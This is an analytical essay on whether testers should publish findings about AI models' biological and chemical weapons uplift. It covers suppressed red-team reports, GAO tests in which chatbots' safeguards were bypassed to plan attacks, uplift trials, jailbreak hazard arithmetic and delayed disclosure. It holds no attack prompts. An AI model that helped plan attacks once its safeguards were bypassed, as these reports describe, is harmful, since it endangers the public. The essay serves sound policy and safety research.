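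An attacker would gain nothing from knowing a test's maximum score, how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities, or whether the red teamers were experts, the last of which OpenAI's report did not specify. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a marking scheme could reveal which parts of a dangerous project a model does well, but they doubt that information hazards explain all the omissions. They conclude that they can do "little more than take what the labs say on trust".

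A hurried author could easily leave out a harmless detail, so an omission doesn't prove concealment. Still, the pattern creates a bad incentive to disclose less. Anthropic drew the most detailed criticism because it had disclosed the most. Ho and Berg couldn't dispute the risk thresholds for OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's or Meta's individual tests because those companies hadn't stated any.

Public tests let outsiders correct a developer. Anthropic's report called a virology troubleshooting benchmark saturated, meaning too easy to be useful for comparing strong models, because the company's model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was 43.8%, which left a lot of room for improvement. They could make that objection only because the benchmark's creators had published its design and results.

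The review dates from June 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it covers. By the time of the review, Anthropic's account of its biological tests had grown from a few paragraphs to more than ten pages in about 15 months, while OpenAI's was shorter than in its reports on earlier models.

If a developer really can't publish the details, it can still let someone independent read them. Deciding that a model falls below a danger threshold takes a lot of judgement, for example about whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the participants knew how to use the model. Outside experts would normally question those judgements after publication. An auditor with the right expertise and no stake in the company could do so privately, then publish a conclusion and their confidence in it.

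On this argument, the information hazard is a reason for more outside scrutiny, because it prevents the usual kind. An auditor could also weigh the attention hazard, which is the risk that announcing a dangerous capability will itself draw attention to it. The company selling the model is badly placed to judge that risk.

### Botulinum toxin H

Withholding information let a mistake go uncorrected in the case of the botulinum toxin papers of October 2013, which were published without the toxin's genetic sequence. Scientists led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. They believed it was the first new type in more than 40 years and that no available treatment could neutralise it, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

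The scientists had consulted several federal agencies about withholding the toxin's genetic details, and the journal's editors had debated it too. David Hooper, the deputy editor, said the omission was meant to be temporary, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP later reported that the journal normally required authors to deposit their sequences but had made an exception.

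Few research groups could study the toxin without that material. When other laboratories obtained the bacterial strain, their results contradicted both original claims. The toxin was much less novel than Arnon's team had believed, and an antitoxin already in the American national stockpile protected mice against it. By December 2014, about 14 months after the announcement, the California department was facing criticism for not sharing the sequence and the strain sooner, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The original alarm did have some basis, because existing antitoxins work less well on this toxin than on the standard types, according to the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

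Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about information hazards can get in the way of assessing a risk. Scientists withheld the sequence because they thought no treatment existed, and withholding it made that belief harder to test. Lewis and colleagues also quote the microbiologist Paul Keim, who wrote in a commentary that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Keim was stating a general principle, and the published record doesn't establish that Arnon's team had such motives.

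The comparison with AI is imperfect because Arnon's mistake made the danger look greater than it was, whereas a developer protecting a product would be tempted to make it look smaller. Secrecy could hide either kind of error, since in both cases the people making the claim control the material needed to check it. But a few expert laboratories corrected Arnon's mistake, which supports sharing with qualified people at least as much as publishing to everyone.

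### Other costs of keeping quiet

Crawford and colleagues, who also warn about spreading dangerous ideas, list several further risks from secrecy, including that dangerous work continues because nobody outside knows enough to object. In 1972, two years before biologists paused their experiments with recombinant DNA, a graduate student casually told fellow students about an experiment her laboratory was considering. Word reached a scientist named Pollack, who warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. Crawford and colleagues add that industry tends to be more private than universities, and so has fewer such conversations.

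Dividing up information can also keep people from seeing what they are helping to make. One hypothetical example is a company that does laboratory work for anonymous customers, with each employee completing one harmless step of a dangerous project. Outside testing has a milder version of this problem. A specialist hired to examine one part of a model's knowledge may never learn that the developer's other specialists found weaknesses in related parts.

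Secrecy also slows defensive work and discourages newcomers. People may conclude that nobody is working on a problem because nobody discusses it, and politicians may decline to fund protection against a threat they have never heard of. Crawford and colleagues support many of these points with what they call toy examples, so their list is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for judging how often it does.

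Gregory Lewis, lead author of the paper on information hazards in biotechnology, disagreed with part of the post in a comment. He thought people in biosecurity often stayed quiet for reasons other than information hazards, because the subject involves powerful interests and political sensitivities, and a clumsy newcomer could alienate officials whose support the field needs. One of the post's authors accepted much of this but still thought people invoked information hazards too readily, and described in-person discussions of disease that ended early even when participants were being careful. Both accounts suggest that outsiders should not assume they know why someone has declined to publish.

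### An American report that never came out

A red teaming exercise in the United States shows how political motives can keep a report from the public. In October 2024, at a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia, testers attacked AI products that four companies had submitted. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in its online contest, which was open to any adult living in the United States. The testers also judged whether the government's official list of AI risks was useful in practice. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the government partner.

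The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a WIRED investigation, attributes the unpublished study to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The testers found 139 new ways to get past the AI products' safeguards. Some products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks, and one shared information about joining terrorist groups. The testers also found that some categories in the official list were too vague to use.

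The report never appeared. One participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website, and notes that the time was January 2025 without explaining the date's significance. Several people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST declined to comment.

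These explanations come from unnamed people, and none of the reported findings involved biology. No one claims that the companies asked for the report to be suppressed. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies could learn about their products' weaknesses, but their customers and competitors could not. Officials could have removed the attack methods and still published the criticism of the risk list, which would have helped other testers without helping an attacker. Instead, they suppressed the whole report, and the companies whose products had failed avoided the publicity.

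### Whether expert readers are enough

Defenders of secrecy reply that a few competent readers are enough to hold a developer to account, and that the general public is a poor judge of such findings. They argue that publishing a chatbot's laboratory advice would mostly inform the few people able to use it, while a trained official could read everything and demand changes without publishing a word. In August 2026, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defended part of the government's private testing on similar grounds. The columnist argued that early access gives officials a head start in understanding what new models can do, including in cyberattack and defence, and that they would want to keep such knowledge private. He conceded that nobody approves medicines by secret methods.

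The United States has since partly tried this idea. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and used to publish its assessments. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing while the administration carried out a new executive order on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but it kept testing models internally. The order asked developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the standards were confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say which companies had taken part.

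By November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing research. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection with the president could bring more money to the centre, whose annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

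The government still had people who could interpret the findings, but the public could no longer tell whether they did this well or whether anyone acted on the results. The government's reviewers can also make mistakes. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the order's classified benchmarks leave no qualified party able to catch errors, and suggests that government-funded research centres act as independent assessors.

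Developers did not impose all this secrecy. OpenAI urged officials to preserve the testing centre and give it more support. The episode is weak evidence that companies seek secrecy, but stronger evidence that they can benefit from it without asking for it. It also shows that expert readers need some protection from the government that employs them, as well as from the company they examine.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published the overall result of its AI tests without revealing its methods. In spring 2026 it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with scenarios involving an explosive device and an attack on the power grid, and got usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the office withheld its prompts and the methods it had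 used to get past safeguards.

Publication let the companies respond. Anthropic objected that the investigators had run too few trials to compare the platforms, and the office agreed. A senator who had requested the audit said her committee would hold an early hearing on such risks. The office chose not to say which chatbot had given which answers, so customers couldn't learn whose safeguards had performed worst. Britain's AI Security Institute had made a similar choice in May 2024, when it published results for five models without naming them.

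## How much a published finding adds to what is already available

Developers often answer worrying reports about chatbots by saying that the information was already public. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did so in April 2026, after biosecurity experts took chatbots' answers to the press, and added that such answers do not enable real-world harm. People who favour restriction reply that a fact buried in a journal is harder to use than the same fact picked out and explained. Each side may be right about different findings, so it helps to ask what a text changes for a particular reader.

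### Three questions about a finding

The extra hazard from a published finding depends on what it adds to the open literature, how many people who want to do harm could not have got that information elsewhere, and whether those people could carry out the remaining steps. These factors multiply, so if nearly everyone who wants the information can already get it, or nobody who lacks it could act on it, even a frightening document adds almost no hazard.

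A language model learns largely from published text, so most of the facts in a transcript are already available somewhere. A transcript can still add something by selecting the relevant facts. Relman said of the chatbot he tested, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and anyone who read his transcript would get those questions as well as the answers. A tester can estimate how much a text adds by comparing a person who has it with a person who has the same task and the same number of hours but only a search engine. Uplift studies use control groups in roughly this way.

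A published transcript adds little if the chatbot would tell anyone the same thing. The number of readers who could not have got the information otherwise therefore depends mostly on the model's safeguards, and publishing a transcript becomes more hazardous as those safeguards improve. Testers who formed their publishing habits when chatbots refused very little may need stricter habits later.

A reader who has the information still has to obtain materials, do the work and notice when it goes wrong. SFist points out that people can now buy synthetic DNA and pay others to do parts of the laboratory work. But according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, nobody can learn from a textbook alone why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next.

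### One answer compared with one jailbreak

This example uses invented numbers to combine the three questions. Suppose that 200 people a year want to make a biological or chemical weapon and look for help online, and that a tester publishes a chatbot's answer about one difficult point on one route to a weapon. If one in 20 of these people is on that route, the answer is relevant to ten of them. If half of those could have got the same explanation elsewhere, five remain. If one in 100 of those could do everything else, the answer adds 0.05 capable attackers a year, or one every 20 years.

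Now suppose the tester publishes a jailbreak instead. It works on any question, so it is relevant to all 200. Half of them could already have got past the safeguards another way, which leaves 100. If one in 100 of those could do everything else, the jailbreak adds one capable attacker a year, 20 times as many as the answer does. Over a longer period, the comparison depends on how soon the developer fixes the weakness.

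| What the tester publishes | How long it stays useful | Capable attackers added over ten years (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Ten years | 0.5 |
| A jailbreak that the developer fixes in two weeks | Two weeks | 0.04 |
| A jailbreak that the developer fixes in six months | Six months | 0.5 |
| A jailbreak for an open-weight model | Ten years | 10 |

While the model is online and the weakness is unfixed, publishing the jailbreak adds hazard much faster than publishing the answer, because the jailbreak works for every route and lets the user ask follow-up questions. If the developer fixes the weakness quickly, the jailbreak adds less hazard in total than the answer. For an open-weight model, the jailbreak is by far the worse of the two to publish.

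The twentyfold difference comes entirely from the assumption that the answer matters to one person in 20. Other assumptions would narrow it. People who use a jailbreak get whatever the model produces, including its mistakes. If only a quarter of them got correct and usable help, the jailbreak would add only five times as much per year as the answer. The twentyfold difference would disappear if the answer settled a point so hard that one in five of its readers could then finish, instead of one in 100.

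Weak safeguards reduce the hazard of publishing either the answer or the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the novices who had AI models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. If nine in ten of the hypothetical attackers could do the same, and so get the answer themselves, the published answer and the jailbreak would each add only a fifth as much as before. A real attacker would probably find it harder than the 89.6% suggests, because the figure comes from participants' written comments, which an AI model sorted, and because participants were answering test questions, not openly asking for a weapon.

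### The first experiments

The numbers above don't include how many people could do the rest or how much a model would help them, which is the hardest part to guess. Researchers began testing this in 2023, when Soice and colleagues, in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, had about three groups of non-scientists question chatbots in a classroom exercise. The chatbots supplied relevant dual-use information, which is useful for both research and harm. Nobody attempted the same task with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added.

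Gopal and colleagues (2023) ran a hackathon in which participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of an open-weight model, the developer's release and one with the safeguards removed. The released version usually refused, while the altered version gave some participants most of the information they wanted. This study also had no comparison group using only the internet, so it is better evidence about what removing safeguards adds than about what AI adds to sources such as a library.

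In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. If the models made no difference at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (*p* = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and it tested models as they stood in summer 2023.

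OpenAI's trial the same year had 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Those with GPT-4 and the internet were slightly more accurate than those with the internet alone, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The gains were not statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes at once. The experts gained more, but they also used a special research version of the model, so their expertise may not explain the difference.

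Later trials by developers suggested larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 participants that found no significant uplift. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the trials used different methods, so the figures don't measure a trend. But they show why a null result from 2024 could not rule out uplift from models only a year newer.

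### Novices working on computers

The best evidence for a large effect is Zhang and colleagues' study of novices working on eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Novices with AI models outscored those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets, though the size of the gap varied.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 5.1% | 27.7% |
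| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Planning a DNA assembly on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Experts working without AI averaged 22.2% on the virology questions and 31.0% on the pathogen questions, and the novices with AI beat them on both. The experts scored higher on general molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

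Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, a figure other papers have repeated. That figure is an odds ratio, while average accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lower end is a substantial gain.

In most of the task sets, the best AI model alone outscored the novices using AI. Many participants checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Participants may have overruled correct answers because they could not tell which were correct. Novices were also poor judges of their own work. Those who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without.

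This study supports the case for restriction because it shows that untrained people can get expert-level answers. It also gives some support to the counterargument that publishing a transcript adds little, because most participants got those answers from public chatbots without apparent trouble. It does not show that anyone could carry the answers out.

### Novices working in a laboratory

Experiments in real laboratories are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein.

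On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, against one of the five without. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had finished, and tests confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. The researchers helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

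Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their study as a pilot. They concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift, since most people without AI could do it. Their observations may be more useful than the scores. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

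The largest public laboratory trial came two months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials as a proxy. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff gave participants safety training and a supply list that included irrelevant items, but no instructions.

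Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that it is only weak evidence against uplift. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

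The AI group appeared to do better on the smaller steps. In the cell culture task, which meant keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

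The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous exchanges, so the trial gives a rough idea of what a novice would have gained from a jailbreak in mid-2025. The measured gain was modest, which supports the view that publication adds little. People who favour restriction can reply that a factor of 1.4 on each step of a long project could add up to a great deal.

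For example, suppose a project has three steps, each with a 40% chance of success, so that 6.4% of people finish. If AI raised the chance at each step to 50%, 12.5% would finish, nearly twice as many. Hong and colleagues' trial would have missed an effect of about that size most of the time. Participants with AI did not finish more often in the trial, so the example shows only that the trial can't rule out such an effect.

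### Why scores on a computer and results in a laboratory differ

Zhang's novices did several times better with AI, while Hong's did hardly any better, although both groups used models from about the same period. One reason is that Zhang's novices answered test questions, and the experts who wrote them had already chosen which details to mention and made sure each question had an answer. In the lab, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them to the chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to a model.

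The advice was also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the senior researchers on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and also found frequent errors. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back.

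Hands-on skill mattered in the trial. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a tool and what healthy cells look like. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, and people who doubt that chatbots are dangerous often cite the need for it as a barrier.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. Cell culture was expected to be hard for beginners because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The support is limited, though, because more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence.

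Robots may also take over some of the handwork. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Leading models already match or beat experts on that benchmark's computer tasks. The robot experiment covered one harmless procedure in an equipped laboratory, and few amateurs own such a robot. For a group that could hire one, the gap between success on a computer and success in the laboratory may be smaller than Hong and colleagues' trial suggests.

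How much a user gains could depend as much on their experience as on the task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference by experience in their cell culture results, but nearly everyone in their trial was a beginner, so it had little chance of detecting one. If the review is right, trials of novices understate how much a published jailbreak would help a biology student.

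### Written attack plans

In two trials from later in 2026, people wrote plans that nobody carried out. The larger one, by Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly for Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those in the biological and chemical groups had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They planned for an imaginary lone attacker with $7,500. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model.

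Experts rated the plans without knowing which had AI help. They found no material uplift in biology. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science, but it helped people revise the practical side of their plans, such as avoiding detection, and this help nearly met the study's test for uplift. Only the radiological plans met that test.

To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. A model that helped only with revision would officially provide none. Developers want a rule like this to avoid false alarms, but outsiders may reasonably want a more sensitive one. For decisions about publication, the results show only how good a plan is on paper, and Gupta and colleagues accept that experts' estimates of success are projections.

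The same researchers collected figures on real plots, which are better evidence of how hard the remaining steps are. Of 89 known biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use (26%) and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to use (55%) and 11 caused at least 100 casualties (3%). Chemical plots were about twice as likely to lead to use, so a published chemical answer may add more hazard than an equally novel biological one, though a successful biological attack could do far more damage.

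The other trial, reported in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

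The trial had no group without AI, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It may show that five hours with a chatbot was too little for most beginners to produce anything an expert would credit. The trial does address the narrower question of what a release adds when similar models are already free to download. That is the right comparison for an open-weight model, but a single outlier makes the result very uncertain. Reflection AI also left several key items out of the scoring guide because it feared the guide itself would be an information hazard, so a high score would not have meant a complete plan.

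### What older results can say about current models

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the models improved during the trial as OpenAI and Anthropic released new ones. In November 2026, Reflection AI compared 13 models that anyone could download. Without human help, these scored between 48% and 61% on the pathogen questions that novices had answered in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the models had averaged 41%. The questions may have changed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that free models have overtaken the best commercial ones of a year earlier.

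The specific mistakes that hindered Hong's participants have become less common. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND show a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong materials for the DNA task and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. If wrong advice was a large part of why AI didn't help, the same trial with 2026 models might give a different result, though only a new trial could confirm this. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

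The failure rate in the internet group is likely to stay relevant longer than the comparison between groups, because it doesn't depend on any model. Fewer than seven in 100 people in that group finished the core tasks, even with free use of a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, but could take longer than eight weeks and would probably be more determined than a student paid by the hour.

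Even a large uplift in a trial would not mean an equal rise in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is a judgement, and some of the forecasters had already overestimated how many participants would finish. But it reflects a sensible view that many would-be attackers fail or give up for reasons that better laboratory skill would not fix.

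### From a model's uplift to a report's hazard

None of these trials gave participants a tester's report. They measure what a person gains from using a model, while the hazard of publishing is what someone who already has models and search engines gains from reading a report about one. Either gain could be larger.

Someone reading a published transcript can't ask the model follow-up questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI kept improving on several task sets as they continued to work with the models, and a reader of someone else's conversation would miss that benefit. But the same novices usually did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't getting the best answers available. An expert's transcript would give them an answer they could not have elicited themselves. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the reader is missing a single fact or runs into a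 long series of small failures.

Zhang and colleagues' study unintentionally provided the closest thing to a test of how much one document helps. For the long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the relevant method. This was the only task set on which AI did not help, and the researchers think the reason is that participants no longer had to find the method. One well-chosen document may thus have helped about as much as a set of chatbots. The evidence is thin, since nobody attempted the task without the paper, some models refused to help, and staff accidentally left out part of the instructions. The paper was also already public, so the result is better evidence of the value of knowing which document to read than of the value of new information.

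Researchers could test a report's hazard directly, using a proxy task. One group would have search engines and public chatbots, a second would also have a tester's report with the dangerous details removed, and a third would have the full transcript. Comparing the third group with the second would show how much the details help, and comparing the second with the first would show how much the report's existence helps. The trial would need far more people than Hong and colleagues had, because the differences are likely to be smaller.

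Until someone does this, both sides have to infer how hazardous a report is from how much uplift the model gives, and that inference is less direct than either side usually admits. If models give novices little practical help, as the laboratory results suggest, then a transcript or a jailbreak adds little. Publication is most hazardous when a model is very helpful and its safeguards work, because a jailbreak then gives people help they could not otherwise get. Developers are aiming for that combination, so a tester who finds a way past strong safeguards has found something more dangerous than the same method would have been in 2023, and more useful for the developer to know about.

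Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a possible attention hazard, because people without training could learn from it that an AI model can stand in for expertise, which might encourage attackers. They published it anyway because they thought hiding the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back safeguards, training and rules on access. They gave only combined results and left out any detail that would help someone act on the finding.

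Withholding the questions and answers was justified, since readers do not need them to understand that scores rose from 5% to 17%. The case for publishing the headline result rests on a judgement that officials and developers would gain more from it than attackers would. That seems right for early 2026, when companies had already announced that they could not rule out such help, so the study mainly added a number to an existing warning. However, the researchers did not quantify the hazard they accepted, and most of them worked or had worked for organisations whose business is testing AI models.

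Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks of publishing and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the board. The Forum's member developers had little reason to block the paper, which reported that their products gave novices no significant advantage. A board with the same members would face a harder decision if a future trial found a large advantage.

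## Whether a delay gives time for a fix

A jailbreak loses most of its hazard once the developer fixes the weakness, so a tester can wait for the fix before publishing. AI testers borrowed this practice, called delayed disclosure, from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. The company sends users a repair, called a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details so that others can learn from the mistake.

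If the company does nothing, the researcher usually publishes anyway. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If a patch reaches users before then, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial meant to get fixes to users sooner. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team also names the company, the product and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. The team still works this way. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on October 30, 2026 with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

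Even in software, reported flaws often aren't fixed quickly. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source programs. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the programs' maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some reports may be recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every patch. Still, AI has made finding flaws much faster, and fixing them apparently hasn't kept up.

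### Why software may be a special case

The comparison with software entered the debate about AI in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Its critics also argued from computer security, where people often say that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that defenders need to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the field was relying too heavily on the comparison.

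Shevlane and Dafoe ask what a disclosure gives to attackers and defenders. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. In biology, it might include a student who can follow a protocol but could not have devised it. Defenders gain if the news makes more people look for a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if it can spread easily.

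Software does well on all of these. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it usually removes the flaw completely. Many programs update themselves over the internet, and a change to a website takes effect at once. Finding a software flaw is also easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well know about a flaw before anyone publishes it.

A delay is less likely to give time for a fix in biology. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and a new virus could be just as hard to protect people against. Publishing how to make one might teach attackers a great deal and leave defenders with nothing they could do about it. Knowing how to build a weapon doesn't always help people defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a design for a uranium centrifuge is no use to someone building a bunker.

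Fixes can be slow outside biology too. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote before ChatGPT, and mostly about misuse that exploits social habits. For example, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. A tester's report on a chatbot may be easier to act on, because the weak point is often the chatbot's safeguards, which its developer can change. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the value of a delay depends on what the tester has found.

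### What a developer can and cannot repair

When a developer hosts the model, it can fix a weakness by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the change reaches every user immediately, including attackers. Delaying publication until then reduces the hazard because the method no longer works by the time anyone reads about it. How much it reduces the hazard depends on the quality of the fix. A filter that recognises one form of an attack may miss a similar one, so the tester should check the fix before publishing. A crude filter can also block legitimate research, which many models already refuse too often.

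Fixing the model makes a transcript of its earlier answers more hazardous, because readers can no longer easily get those answers from the model themselves. A tester who has waited for the fix therefore still has reason to withhold the transcript.

Several developers' models may share a weakness, since companies train their models in similar ways on similar text. If the tester tells only one developer, publication exposes all the others. If the tester tells all of them, more people learn the method in advance, and the slowest developer determines when publication is safe. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 80% chance of fixing the problem within 90 days. The chance that all five finish on time is only about 33%. A 90-day delay would reduce the hazard from the models that were fixed, but attackers could switch to any that were not.

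AI testers have no settled procedure for notifying companies before publishing a weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had widely varying impressions of whether and when to do so, and that companies differed greatly in how likely they were to answer a report. A tester who reports a weakness shared by several companies' models may therefore get a fix from one company and no reply from another.

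Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so delaying disclosure after release mostly postpones the hazard. A private report is far more useful before release, because the developer can still repair the model or decide not to publish it. If a tester spends three months deciding whom to tell, the developer may release the model in the meantime, after which a complete fix is no longer possible.

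No manufacturer can patch dangerous knowledge. A few years ago, a team testing an AI model for drug discovery found that it could propose, in less than six hours, 40,000 molecules predicted to act like nerve agents, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team published a warning but withheld the structures. A 90-day deadline would have made no sense, because there was nobody to report the molecules to and nothing anyone could have repaired in that time.

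A delay can still reduce this kind of hazard if someone uses the time to build a defence. In 2013, a journal omitted the botulinum sequence in the hope that an antitoxin would come first. But medicines take years to develop, and some threats may never have one. A limit of months, such as the 12 that the Frontier Model Forum has suggested, suits software fixes better than drug development. Testers could instead tie publication to an event, such as the approval of a treatment, but that event might never happen.

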